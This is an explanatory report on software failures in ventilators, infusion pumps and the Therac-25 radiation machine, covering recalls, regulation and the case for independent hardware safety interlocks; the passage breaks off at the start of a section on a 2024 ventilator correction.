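# Software Failures in Hospital Devices: Ventilators, Infusion Pumps and the Safety of Networked Medical Equipment

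## How software controls treatment, and what counts as a failure

A mechanical ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs, nutrients or blood products, into the body at a controlled rate. Both contain a computer whose program controls how far a valve opens, how fast a motor turns and when an alarm sounds. A software failure in such a device is any behaviour of the program that gives the patient the wrong treatment or gives the staff wrong information about that treatment.

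From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including deaths. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on these pumps lists software defects among the most common types of problem reported, along with confusing screens and mechanical or electrical breakdowns.

### One breath through a ventilator

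For a sedated adult who makes no effort to breathe, a clinician might use the ventilator's screen to set a tidal volume (the volume of each breath) of 500 millilitres, a rate of 20 breaths a minute, and a 1-to-2 ratio of time breathing in to time breathing out. Other settings fix the share of oxygen and the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths.

The software uses these numbers to calculate how long each breath in should last. *A Novel Ventilator Design for COVID-19 and Resource-Limited Settings*, which describes a prototype, gives the formula as 60 divided by the rate, multiplied by 1/(1 + E), where E is the breathing-out part of the ratio. With the settings above, that is 3 seconds times one third, so the machine has 1 second to deliver half a litre.

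Delivered volume is flow summed over time, V = ∫ Q dt, where Q is the flow at each instant. If the flow is constant, volume is flow multiplied by time, so 30 litres a minute, or 0.5 litres a second, delivers 0.5 litres in one second. The simulated breath in *Whole-lung finite-element models for mechanical ventilation and respiratory research applications* also delivers 0.5 litres in one second, followed by a quarter-second pause and two seconds of breathing out.

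Real flow is never quite constant, so the software corrects it many times within each breath. It does this with a control loop. On each pass, the program typically reads the flow and pressure sensors, compares the readings with the target, calculates a correction and moves a valve or motor. A common rule for the correction is PID control, which combines the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *The HDvent Emergency Ventilator System* (2020) reports that one pass through the ventilator's main program takes about 15 milliseconds, which allows about 65 passes in a one-second inspiration.

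Rebelo, Neutel and colleagues (2021), in *ATENA*, describe the hardware around such a loop in a ventilator that a Portuguese team built during the COVID-19 pandemic. One valve controls the air and another the oxygen, each with its own flow sensor, while an oxygen cell checks the mixture. Pressure sensors on the tubes to and from the patient let the software estimate the pressure at the airway. Another valve stays shut while the lungs fill, then opens so they can empty by their own elasticity.

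Alarm checks use the same readings. In *Volume Control of Low-Cost Ventilator with Automatic Set-Point Adaptation* (2020), the program sums the measured flow and sounds an alarm if the total falls short of the target. Excessive pressure sets off another alarm and ends the breath early. Ending the breath is a software interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action (here, further inflation) unless set conditions hold. Software that runs late can also be dangerous. The research ventilator in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (2021) aborts a run if its software falls significantly behind, if tubing disconnects, or if pressure or volume goes too high.

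All of this depends on the sensors. If a flow sensor reads 20 per cent low, the program closes the valve when its running total reaches 500 millilitres, but the patient has received 625. The screen shows 500 and the volume alarm stays silent, unless a second sensor contradicts the first. Designers therefore add protection that needs no software. The ATENA ventilator has a mechanical relief valve, adjustable up to 60 centimetres of water (the usual unit of airway pressure). It also has a one-way valve that lets the patient draw in air if the machine supplies none, though this does little for a patient too sedated to inhale.

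No ventilator delivers exactly the volume it is set to, so a failure has to mean a departure from a stated requirement. Rebelo and colleagues tested their machine against an international standard that allows a volume error of 4 millilitres plus 15 per cent of the setting, or 79 millilitres at their setting of 500. Over 24 hours and 28,800 breaths on an artificial lung, the average volume drifted from about 513 millilitres to about 520, well inside the limit. Volume is one of many requirements. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports 319 in a ventilator specification that a 2024 conference set as a case study, including 45 for the controller, 26 for the alarms and 107 for the screen. A program that satisfies every requirement on such a list can still injure someone if the list omits a situation that arises at the bedside.

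### Infusion pumps: the wrong rate and the unnoticed stop

An infusion pump has a simpler mechanical task than a ventilator. The user, usually a nurse, programs a rate and a duration, and a motor pushes a syringe piston or turns rollers that squeeze fluid along a tube. A hazard is a condition of the device or its surroundings that can lead to injury. The main hazards with a pump are that it delivers fluid at the wrong rate or stops without anyone noticing.

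Wrong infusion rates often start with an error at the keypad. The FDA's white paper describes a defect called "key bounce", in which a pump occasionally registered one keystroke as two. A nurse who typed 10 millilitres an hour could then have programmed 100, and the motor control, working as designed, would deliver ten times the intended dose. Staff who look after several patients rely on alarms to learn that a pump has stopped. The FDA had reports of pumps that failed to sound programmed alarms when problems occurred, and of others that sounded alarms when nothing was wrong.

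Many hospitals therefore use "smart" pumps, which hold a drug library, a file of drugs with their usual concentrations and dose limits. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, 89.5 per cent of US hospitals reported using them in 2018. If a dose is outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the user can override. If it is outside a hard limit, the user must reprogram the infusion or leave the dose-checking software. The library might catch the tenfold error above, but only if someone has set a suitable limit for that drug and the nurse is using the library. Frequent needless warnings make users more likely to override them.

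### Why a software fault differs from a worn part

Maintenance staff cannot prevent software failures by checking for wear and replacing parts on a schedule, as they can with bearings. Bearings wear at a different speed in each machine and often become noisy before they seize. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a guidance document still in use, notes that software does not wear out and that a manufacturer can easily make thousands of copies that function exactly like the original. An error in the original is therefore in every copy. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer BMC Medical told the FDA, after the fact, of a recall covering 20,160 breathing devices with the same defect in their firmware, the software built into a device. The company had not reported the correction to customers, according to the FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)*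 (2026).

A software fault may have no effect for years. Programs follow different instructions for different inputs, so a defect in rarely used instructions does nothing until the right combination of events occurs. IVTeam's *Smiths Medical recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps full alert* quotes a 2021 FDA notice about a syringe pump that could deliver too much or too little after someone interrupted an initial or extra dose, primed the pump (filled its tubing) and then restarted the infusion, all of which are ordinary nursing tasks.

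Elapsed time can also trigger a failure. The FDA's *Hamilton Medical Inc. Recalls HAMILTON-C1, C2, C3, T1 Ventilators for Software Issues* describes machines that could stop ventilating if they ran for more than 91 days without a restart in the setting for newborns. A 24-hour endurance test like the one on ATENA would be too short to trigger this failure, however many machines were tested. When the Hamilton ventilators stopped, they sounded an alarm and entered what the manufacturer calls the "ambient state". This is a safe state, the condition a device enters when it detects a fault it cannot handle. The term "safe state" can mislead, because the patient may have no breathing support until someone arrives with a hand-operated resuscitator.

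Repairing software can introduce new faults. The FDA warns in its validation guidance that a seemingly small change to one part of a program can cause serious problems elsewhere. When the agency analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 to software, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes made after the product first went on sale. The figures are too old to show today's proportions, but they explain why the FDA asks manufacturers to examine how each change affects the whole program, not just the altered part.

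### Safety, security and the path to the patient record

Engineers use "safety" for protection against harm from faults and mistakes, and "security" for protection against harm from unauthorised action. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let someone without permission change, read or disable a device. Safety and security were easier to separate when a pump interacted only with the patient and the person beside it, but many pumps are now on a network.

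*Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual arrangement for infusion pumps. Each pump connects by Wi-Fi to a pump server, which manages the pumps and acts as their gateway to other systems, including the electronic patient record. A networked ventilator can send its readings and alarms to the record through a similar gateway. Many of these messages follow HL7, a family of standards for exchanging clinical data between devices and hospital computer systems.

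The pump sends data on what the patient received to the patient record, and it receives drug libraries and software updates. On some systems, it also receives prescriptions through auto-programming, in which the record system sends the ordered drug and rate to the pump, and the nurse checks them and starts the pump.

Hospitals want this connection because it removes a step at which people mistype. *Beyond Human Error* cites a 2025 study by Borrelli and colleagues in which the link reduced administration errors by 15.4 to 54.8 per cent. Such evidence needs care, though. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) reviewed five earlier studies, all of which compared error rates before and after connection without a concurrent control group. They judged all five to be at serious risk of bias, since training or reorganisation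 in the same period could account for some of the improvement.

The same link can also carry a wrong instruction. In February 2025 the manufacturer Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD) warned customers about software that connects its Alaris pumps to patient records. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* explains that programming requests could back up and reach the pump late, showing a rate or dose that no longer matched the current infusion. A nurse who accepted the outdated values would give the wrong treatment. The FDA listed no injuries. No attack was involved, so this was a safety problem rather than a security one, but O'Brien and colleagues also list changes to prescribed doses among the threats from unauthorised access, and a wrong dose could do the patient the same harm in either case.

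The remedies overlap only in part. A nurse who checks the values before pressing start may catch both a stale request and a forged one. Checking the sender's identity would stop the forged request but not the stale one, which comes from a legitimate system. Some security measures also create hazards. O'Brien and colleagues warn that ordinary malware protection can impair a pump's operation.

### Manufacturers, hospitals and the regulator

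The manufacturer designs the device and must show that its software, including any components bought from other firms, suits the intended use. The hospital chooses the device, maintains its drug library, connects it to a network and trains the users. The regulator decides which devices may be sold and oversees how manufacturers respond to problems.

In the United States, many devices of low to moderate risk reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* page equates this with being as safe and effective as the earlier device. High-risk devices need premarket approval instead, and lower-risk devices with no earlier equivalent go through a route called De Novo, as the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains. Because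 clearance rests on a comparison, how much a hospital can infer from it about new software depends on how closely the two devices resemble each other and on the manufacturer's evidence about the differences.

A recall, in ordinary speech, means that a product goes back to its maker. For medical devices the term is wider. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* includes corrections, which fix a device where it is, as well as removals. Many software recalls are updates to machines that stay in use throughout, and the 2025 Alaris notice was one of them. The company normally starts the recall itself, and the FDA then assigns a class according to the danger. The FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* gives the formal wording:

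- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious adverse health consequences or death.
- Class II: possible temporary or medically reversible consequences, or a remote probability of serious ones.
- Class III: adverse health consequences are not likely.

Of the 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, 14 were Class I and 70 were Class II. The class describes the harm that could happen, so a Class I recall may involve no known injury. It also does not require a motor or valve to malfunction, because clinicians can do harm by adjusting treatment from a false record even when the machine is otherwise running normally. In November 2026 the supplier React Health announced a correction for a breathing device that may record incorrect pressure statistics in one mode, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026). EconoTimes' *FDA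 Lists Class I Recall for Luna G3 BPAP System Devices* (2026) put the number of devices at 7,533.

An adverse event report states that a device may have caused or contributed to harm, or malfunctioned in a way that could. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file them for certain events. A report does not establish cause, and the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page warns that the reports alone cannot show how often a problem occurs.

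### The assurance problem

Before a device goes on sale, somebody has to decide that its software is good enough. The FDA conceded in its 2002 guidance that "it is hard to know how much evidence is enough", since a developer cannot test forever. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. The FDA estimates that pump software may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. It is easier to inspect the manufacturer's development process, but the agency regards a sound process as only indirect evidence about the resulting program.

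The manufacturer's evidence is also specific to the software version, settings and surroundings in which it was gathered. These change when the manufacturer issues an update, a pharmacist revises the dose limits in the drug library, or the hospital replaces a server or connects a new record system. Any of these changes can alter what reaches the patient, and the people who make one may know little about the others. O'Brien and colleagues built their secure pump network in a laboratory and acknowledged that it did not reproduce the complexity of a real hospital's network.

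The assurance problem is how to justify confidence in a device under these conditions. A manufacturer may have sound tests of last year's version, and a hospital may have used the device for years without an accident, but neither can assume that this evidence still applies after the next change.

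## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the software partly from code used in earlier machines. AECL told hospitals more than once that an overdose was impossible.

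No government held a formal inquiry. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits, company letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn almost nothing about how AECL managed its software development or about the one programmer who wrote the code. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, according to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article that draws on interviews with hospital physicists. AECL told Rose that the 1993 account was inaccurate in places but declined to say where.

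### The beam and the turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons to form a narrow beam. Electrons can treat a tumour near the skin directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target that converts their energy into X-rays.

The two modes need different equipment in the path of the beam. In electron mode, magnets sweep the beam across the treatment area so that no single spot receives too much. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evens out the radiation but absorbs much of it, so the machine needs about 100 times as much electron current as in electron mode.

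On the Therac-25, this equipment sat on a turntable that the computer rotated. A third position, the "field light", put a mirror in the beam's path so an ordinary lamp could show where the beam would fall. The main hazard was a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, because nothing would then spread or weaken the beam before it hit the patient.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and used software for many of these protective functions. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

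### Six overdoses

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The doses below are in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but these overdoses were confined to small areas of the body, and some patients survived.

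| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | The patient died of her cancer in November; had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in the 1987 accident there | The patient needed skin grafts and had a minor lasting disability |
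| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | The patient died of complications five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads when AECL recreated the fault | The patient died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications from the overdose |

These doses are rough estimates. Hospitals that recreated the faults measured very different totals because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine.

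The software faults behind the two Tyler accidents and the 1987 Yakima accident are fairly well established. Rose also blames the 1987 fault for the Hamilton accident and the earlier one at Yakima. An FDA official thought it probably caused the Hamilton accident, but Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses.

### Tyler: a correction made within eight seconds

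On 21 March 1986 a man who had had a tumour removed from his back came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth radiation treatment. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. An experienced technician typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most treatments used X-rays. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up to change the entry to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added the return-key shortcut after users complained that typing everything twice took too long. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

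The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed "treatment pause", which normally meant a minor problem, and listed the dose delivered as 6 units of the 202 requested. The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause.

The patient felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the treatment room door. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

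The program consisted of several tasks that ran concurrently, with the computer switching rapidly between them. They passed information to each other through shared memory. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from a description that AECL gave the FDA, which left some questions open:

1. The user enters "x" and moves down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode in shared memory and sets a flag to record that data entry is complete.
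2. The data-entry task reads the mode, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and sends them to the hardware. It then calls a routine to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds, the user moves back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The keyboard task stores the new mode.
4. The magnet routine is supposed to abandon its work if it detects an edit. However, it looks for edits only during the delay for the first magnet, because it then clears the flag that tells it to look. It misses any edit made while it sets the remaining magnets.
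5. The data-entry task finds the "complete" flag set and moves the program on to its final checks. The flag records only that the cursor has reached the command line at some point, so it gives no warning that the user has since gone back. The task does not read the mode again.
6. A separate task does read the new mode, and it turns the turntable to the electron position.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program did not check whether the beam and turntable settings matched.

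Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks run. Such faults are hard to find by testing because the same keystrokes may cause no trouble when entered more slowly. Skilled users were more likely to trigger this one, since someone who had entered hundreds of prescriptions could easily make the correction within 8 seconds.

The dose display was wrong for a different reason. The machine measured radiation with ion chambers, sensors that detect the electric charge radiation produces in a gas. The concentrated beam overwhelmed them, so they gave a low reading. A user who saw that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered could reasonably think that the patient still needed most of the treatment.

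The error message did not help her either. A sheet on the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as "dose input 2", which, an AECL technician later testified, meant a dose that was either too high or too low. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's 1995 book on software safety, adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development. The pause was meant to be a safe state, but the operator could leave it with one keystroke. Stops were also routine. A therapist at another hospital reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler user testified that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible.

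### Hospitals that heard of no other cases

After the March accident, two AECL engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, the company also said it knew of no other overexposures. Three earlier overexposures had occurred, and AECL had received at least some warning of each.

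In 1985 Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, telephoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company told him this was impossible. The patient sued that autumn, and AECL still did not investigate. US law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990.

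At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing the proceed key, and the same thing happened until the machine had made five attempts. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, so it redesigned the switch system and added a software check. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

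AECL admitted to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident", so it had no basis for saying how much less likely a repeat had become. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company combined the switch's failure probability with those of the other interlocks, which would have left software out of the calculation. The Canadian regulator and a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic both asked for a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at that stage. US hospitals received a letter telling them to check the equipment by eye, but it did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

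The figure of five orders of magnitude misled the staff at Yakima. When a woman treated there in December 1985 developed a striped burn on her hip, they considered the machine an unlikely cause because AECL had modified it three months earlier. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. AECL wrote back that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

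At Tyler, AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm tested the machine and found no electrical fault that could explain it. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who felt "fire" on the side of his face.

Hager took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them repeated the sequence until Malfunction 54 appeared. They found that it appeared only when they made the edit quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

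AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable its contacts with tape. The FDA judged the letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or explain the danger. The agency declared the machine defective and required a full plan of corrections.

### The same error on the Therac-20

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago that used a Therac-20 to train students, heard about the Tyler accidents and wanted to know whether the older machine had the same problem. At first he could not reproduce the error. He then noticed that whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The failures would then stop for months.

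New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the blown fuses to the same programming error that had caused the Tyler overdoses. AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, although its quality assurance manager apparently did not know this.

On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored whether the magnets were spreading the electron beam and kept the beam off if they were not, whatever the program commanded. The error therefore blew some fuses and caused delays at the Chicago centre, but it put no patient in danger.

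The same protection had hidden the error. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had recognised a software fault. A company looking at the Therac-20's clinical record could easily have concluded that the software kept patients safe, when the circuits were protecting them.

### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987 a patient at Yakima was due to receive a total of 86 rads from two small exposures to make images on film, followed by an X-ray treatment. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", and he turned on the beam.

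During the machine's setup, a program routine ran several hundred times as it waited for other parts to be ready. On each pass it added 1 to a number in shared memory. Another task checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero.

The number was stored in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. As a result, the program skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the user happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes. Having recorded no turntable fault, the program turned on the full beam while the mirror was still in its path.

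The field-light position had no ion chamber because AECL expected no beam there, and the console displayed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused. The user pressed the proceed key, and the patient received a second exposure. AECL's tests indicated 4,000 to 5,000 rads per exposure. The user had forgotten to remove the film from under the patient, which helped the hospital's physicist work out what had happened. He exposed new film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the marks appeared to match those on the original film.

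AECL repaired the fault by having the routine store a fixed non-zero number instead of counting. Finding the fault beforehand would have been much harder. A tester who deliberately left the turntable in the wrong position and gave the command at random moments would have had a 1 in 256 chance of exposing it on each attempt, and would have needed about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once.

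### The return to hardware protection

In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. By then the FDA knew of two more software problems. After a user entered the command to start the beam, pressing certain editing keys could trigger the exposure. If someone prescribed a very low dose, the program could substitute a preset value without notifying the user. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced there were no other dangerous errors.

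The FDA now demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. Hospital physicists, who had begun sharing information, met AECL and the regulators in March. According to Rose, they passed a resolution calling for a hardware solution regardless of any changes the company made to the software. The final plan, in July 1987, included a sensor that independently showed the turntable's position and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, a more serious category than the Class II it had assigned to the recall after the Hamilton accident.

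When the FDA asked AECL for a test plan, the company replied that it had no single plan because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". An FDA reviewer later found that data AECL had submitted to show that the editing fault was fixed appeared to show that it remained. AECL blamed a technician for filling in the form incorrectly.

After AECL installed the new protection at Yakima, the physicist David Judd tested it. He and an AECL representative fired the beam into plastic while disconnecting the safety mechanisms one by one. They also restored the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software. Judd told Rose that the radiation monitor still shut the machine down.

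The test was demanding, but it used only one machine and mainly covered faults that AECL already knew about. A monitor that reacts to a single excessive pulse would also miss smaller errors, including the underdoses of 10 to 30 per cent that hospitals had complained about.

### Coding error or unsafe design?

Short accounts of the Therac-25 accidents usually attribute the patients' deaths to a software bug, with obvious reason. The Tyler overdoses would not have happened if the magnet routine had kept looking for edits and the program had also tracked whether the user was still editing. If the counter involved in the Yakima accident had held a fixed number, the 1987 patient would have received the intended treatment.

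Leveson and Turner consider this explanation misleading, because it suggests that correcting the known errors would have made the machine safe. Correcting the Tyler fault would not have fixed the Yakima counter, which was in a different part of the program. In their view, complex software always contains another error, so no single error should be able to cause an injury. The more basic mistake was to remove independent protection and rely on software alone.

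The Therac-20 is strong evidence for their view, since the same error injured nobody on a machine with hardware protection. The comparison is imperfect because the two machines differed in other ways and AECL reused only some of the code. Judd's test comes closer to a controlled comparison, since the machine and the old software were unchanged and the added monitor stopped the beam.

An independent limit on radiation can protect the patient from a programming error or a broken switch before anyone knows which is at fault. Without one, engineers must find the fault before they can make the machine safe, and AECL failed to do this after the Hamilton accident.

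A safety device has to measure the right thing. The turntable position sensor that the Canadian regulator requested in 1985 would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose if AECL had connected it to shut off the beam. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a valid position but the beam was wrong for that position. Preventing that overdose required a check on the radiation itself, or on whether the beam and turntable settings matched.

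Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents to several causes, including poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's lack of any procedure for following up every reported incident. The lack of follow-up may have mattered as much as the design. A thorough investigation of Still's question in June 1985 could have exposed the hazard before the other five patients were hurt, although nobody can know whether it would have found the faults.

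In her 1995 account, Leveson attributes AECL's confidence to confusing reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. At Tyler the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. Such a record shows that failures are uncommon under the conditions met so far, but it gives little indication of how much harm a rare failure will do.

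### Thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, returned to the case and found that engineers were still making many of the same mistakes. Companies continued to replace hardware interlocks and backups with software. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it, so one program error could disable both the normal function and its protection. Similar radiation overdoses had continued, and she judged the FDA's follow-through weak after an impressive initial response.

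She also warns against treating the Therac-25 as a typical software accident, because it involved coding errors. In nearly all the accidents she knows of, the program did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete. She therefore wants engineers to spend more effort identifying what a system must never do and less proving that the code matches its specification.

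She also makes a broader criticism of numerical risk estimates, writing that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a calculated probability to argue that the accident could not happen. Her three decades of experience give this claim weight, but her sample includes only accidents. It leaves out systems that had similar calculations and never failed, so it cannot show how often such estimates are misleading.

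As an alternative, she points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy had lost an average of one submarine every three years before the programme began, but in the 54 years since, it had lost none that were certified under it. Other improvements in submarines may explain part of the difference.

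Leveson is equally critical of designs that expect users to catch errors without giving them the information to do so. Some newer safety-critical systems she had reviewed let a user switch off the alarms without showing the next user that they were off.

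## Ventilators that stop, under-deliver or warn too late

A ventilator that switches off may leave its patient unable to breathe, so its designers often have no fully safe response to a fault, whereas a radiation machine can protect its patient by switching off. Since 2023, manufacturers have recalled ventilators that could stop, deliver the wrong volume or sound an alarm late. The recall notices describe what users will see and what to do, but give few details of the software faults.

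### The 91-day stop

On 15 June 2023 Hamilton Medical emailed US hospitals about the 91-day fault in the newborn setting of its C1, C2, C3 and T1 ventilators. Healio's *Hamilton Medical recalls more than 20,000 ventilators due to software issues* (2023) lists 21,429 affected devices in the United States. The FDA classified the recall as Class I and reported 80 complaints but no injuries or deaths.

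Eighty complaints across 21,429 machines is about four per thousand. This is not a failure rate, because newborn ventilation is an optional use of these models and the fault could not appear in a machine never used for it.

The fault put the ventilator into Ambient State, in which it sounds an alarm but provides no active ventilation. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall HAMILTON C1 Ventilator* (2023), someone has to switch off the power to leave that state, and the ventilator must then pass a service check before it is used on a patient again.

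Hamilton uses Ambient State as a general response to serious faults. The FDA reported that in July 2023 Hamilton sent hospitals similar instructions about a hardware problem in the C1, T1 and MR-1. According to the *HAMILTON-C3 Operator's Manual*, the C3 also has a less drastic fallback called safety ventilation, which depends on the patient's weight. The recall notices do not explain why the 91-day fault led to a complete stop instead.

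An alarm only helps if someone hears it, reaches the bed, recognises that the machine has stopped and starts squeezing a resuscitator bag. Some patients can breathe for themselves in the meantime, but a very premature or heavily sedated baby may not.

A recent hardware fault suggests that even a loud alarm may not be enough. In June 2026 Resmed warned that a component in some of its Astral ventilators could leak and damage the circuit board. The ventilator would then enter what the company calls a "fail-safe state", in which it stops treatment and sounds an alarm at maximum volume. The FDA's *Ventilator Correction* notice for the Astral lists five serious injuries associated with the fault and no deaths. The FDA advised families to keep a backup ventilator or hand resuscitator ready. It also told patients to keep using the affected machines unless a clinician instructed otherwise, because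 replacement boards were scarce and going without a ventilator could be more dangerous.

### Ninety-one days of what?

The FDA's public notice and its recall database describe the Hamilton fault differently, and the difference matters to hospitals. The notice refers to use for more than 91 days "without a restart", which suggests one unbroken period that few babies would need. The database gives the manufacturer's reason for the recall as a fault after about 91 days of "cumulative use". Read alone, that could mean the total since the machine was new, in which case restarting it would not prevent the fault.

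Hamilton Medical's *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, a later notice to customers, combines the two, describing a device used "accumulatively for 91 days without restarting". This probably means that separate periods of use add up until someone restarts the machine. Hamilton also warned that switching to standby was not enough. A ventilator used for one newborn after another, with only standby in between, could apparently reach the limit even if no baby had spent more than a few weeks on it. The notices do not specify whether time in standby counts towards the 91 days.

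Hamilton recommended restarting the ventilator whenever staff changed the breathing tubes, usually every 28 days. This is convenient because the patient already needs another source of breaths while the tubes are off. A hospital could miss two restarts in a row and still be in time on day 84, but missing a third would take the machine past the limit.

Routine maintenance would not have been frequent enough. The C3 manual calls for a general service every 5,000 hours or once a year, whichever comes first. For a machine in constant use, 5,000 hours is about 208 days.

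The permanent fix was new software. The June 2023 letter offered an update for the C1 and T1, and Hamilton announced one for the C3 later. The web form on which customers acknowledged the C3 update described the problem as one with "the reporting of battery life", apparently text left over from a different notice, so a hospital that relied on the form alone would have recorded the wrong fault.

The FDA lists the cause only as "software design," so hospitals cannot tell whether the same mistake could affect other ventilator functions, or how Hamilton established that the new version was free of it.

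### Other interruptions, and their causes

In 2024 Hamilton recalled a different model, the C6, for a software problem that stopped ventilation and left users to restart it themselves. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported four ways to do this, including selecting new settings and switching the machine off and on. Hamilton acknowledged that the problem could last until the user understood it. The FDA placed the recall in Class I, although it could affect only 68 devices.

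An unexpected ventilator restart may look like a software fault when the cause is mechanical. In September 2026 the FDA issued an early alert about the VOCSN ventilator after its manufacturer, React Health, found that an internal cable connector could work loose. The software then loses communication with the board that measures flow, and the ventilator can reboot. *FDA Issues Early Alert on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026) reports that by 12 August the company had no reports of serious injury or of a reboot during a patient's treatment, which it considered a remote possibility. New software might have changed how the ventilator responded to a loose connector, but someone still had to inspect the connector.

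### The Trilogy Evo correction of 2024

A ventilator that keeps running can also harm a patient if it delivers too little air or oxygen while the screen shows the intended amount, so staff have no obvious reason to intervene.

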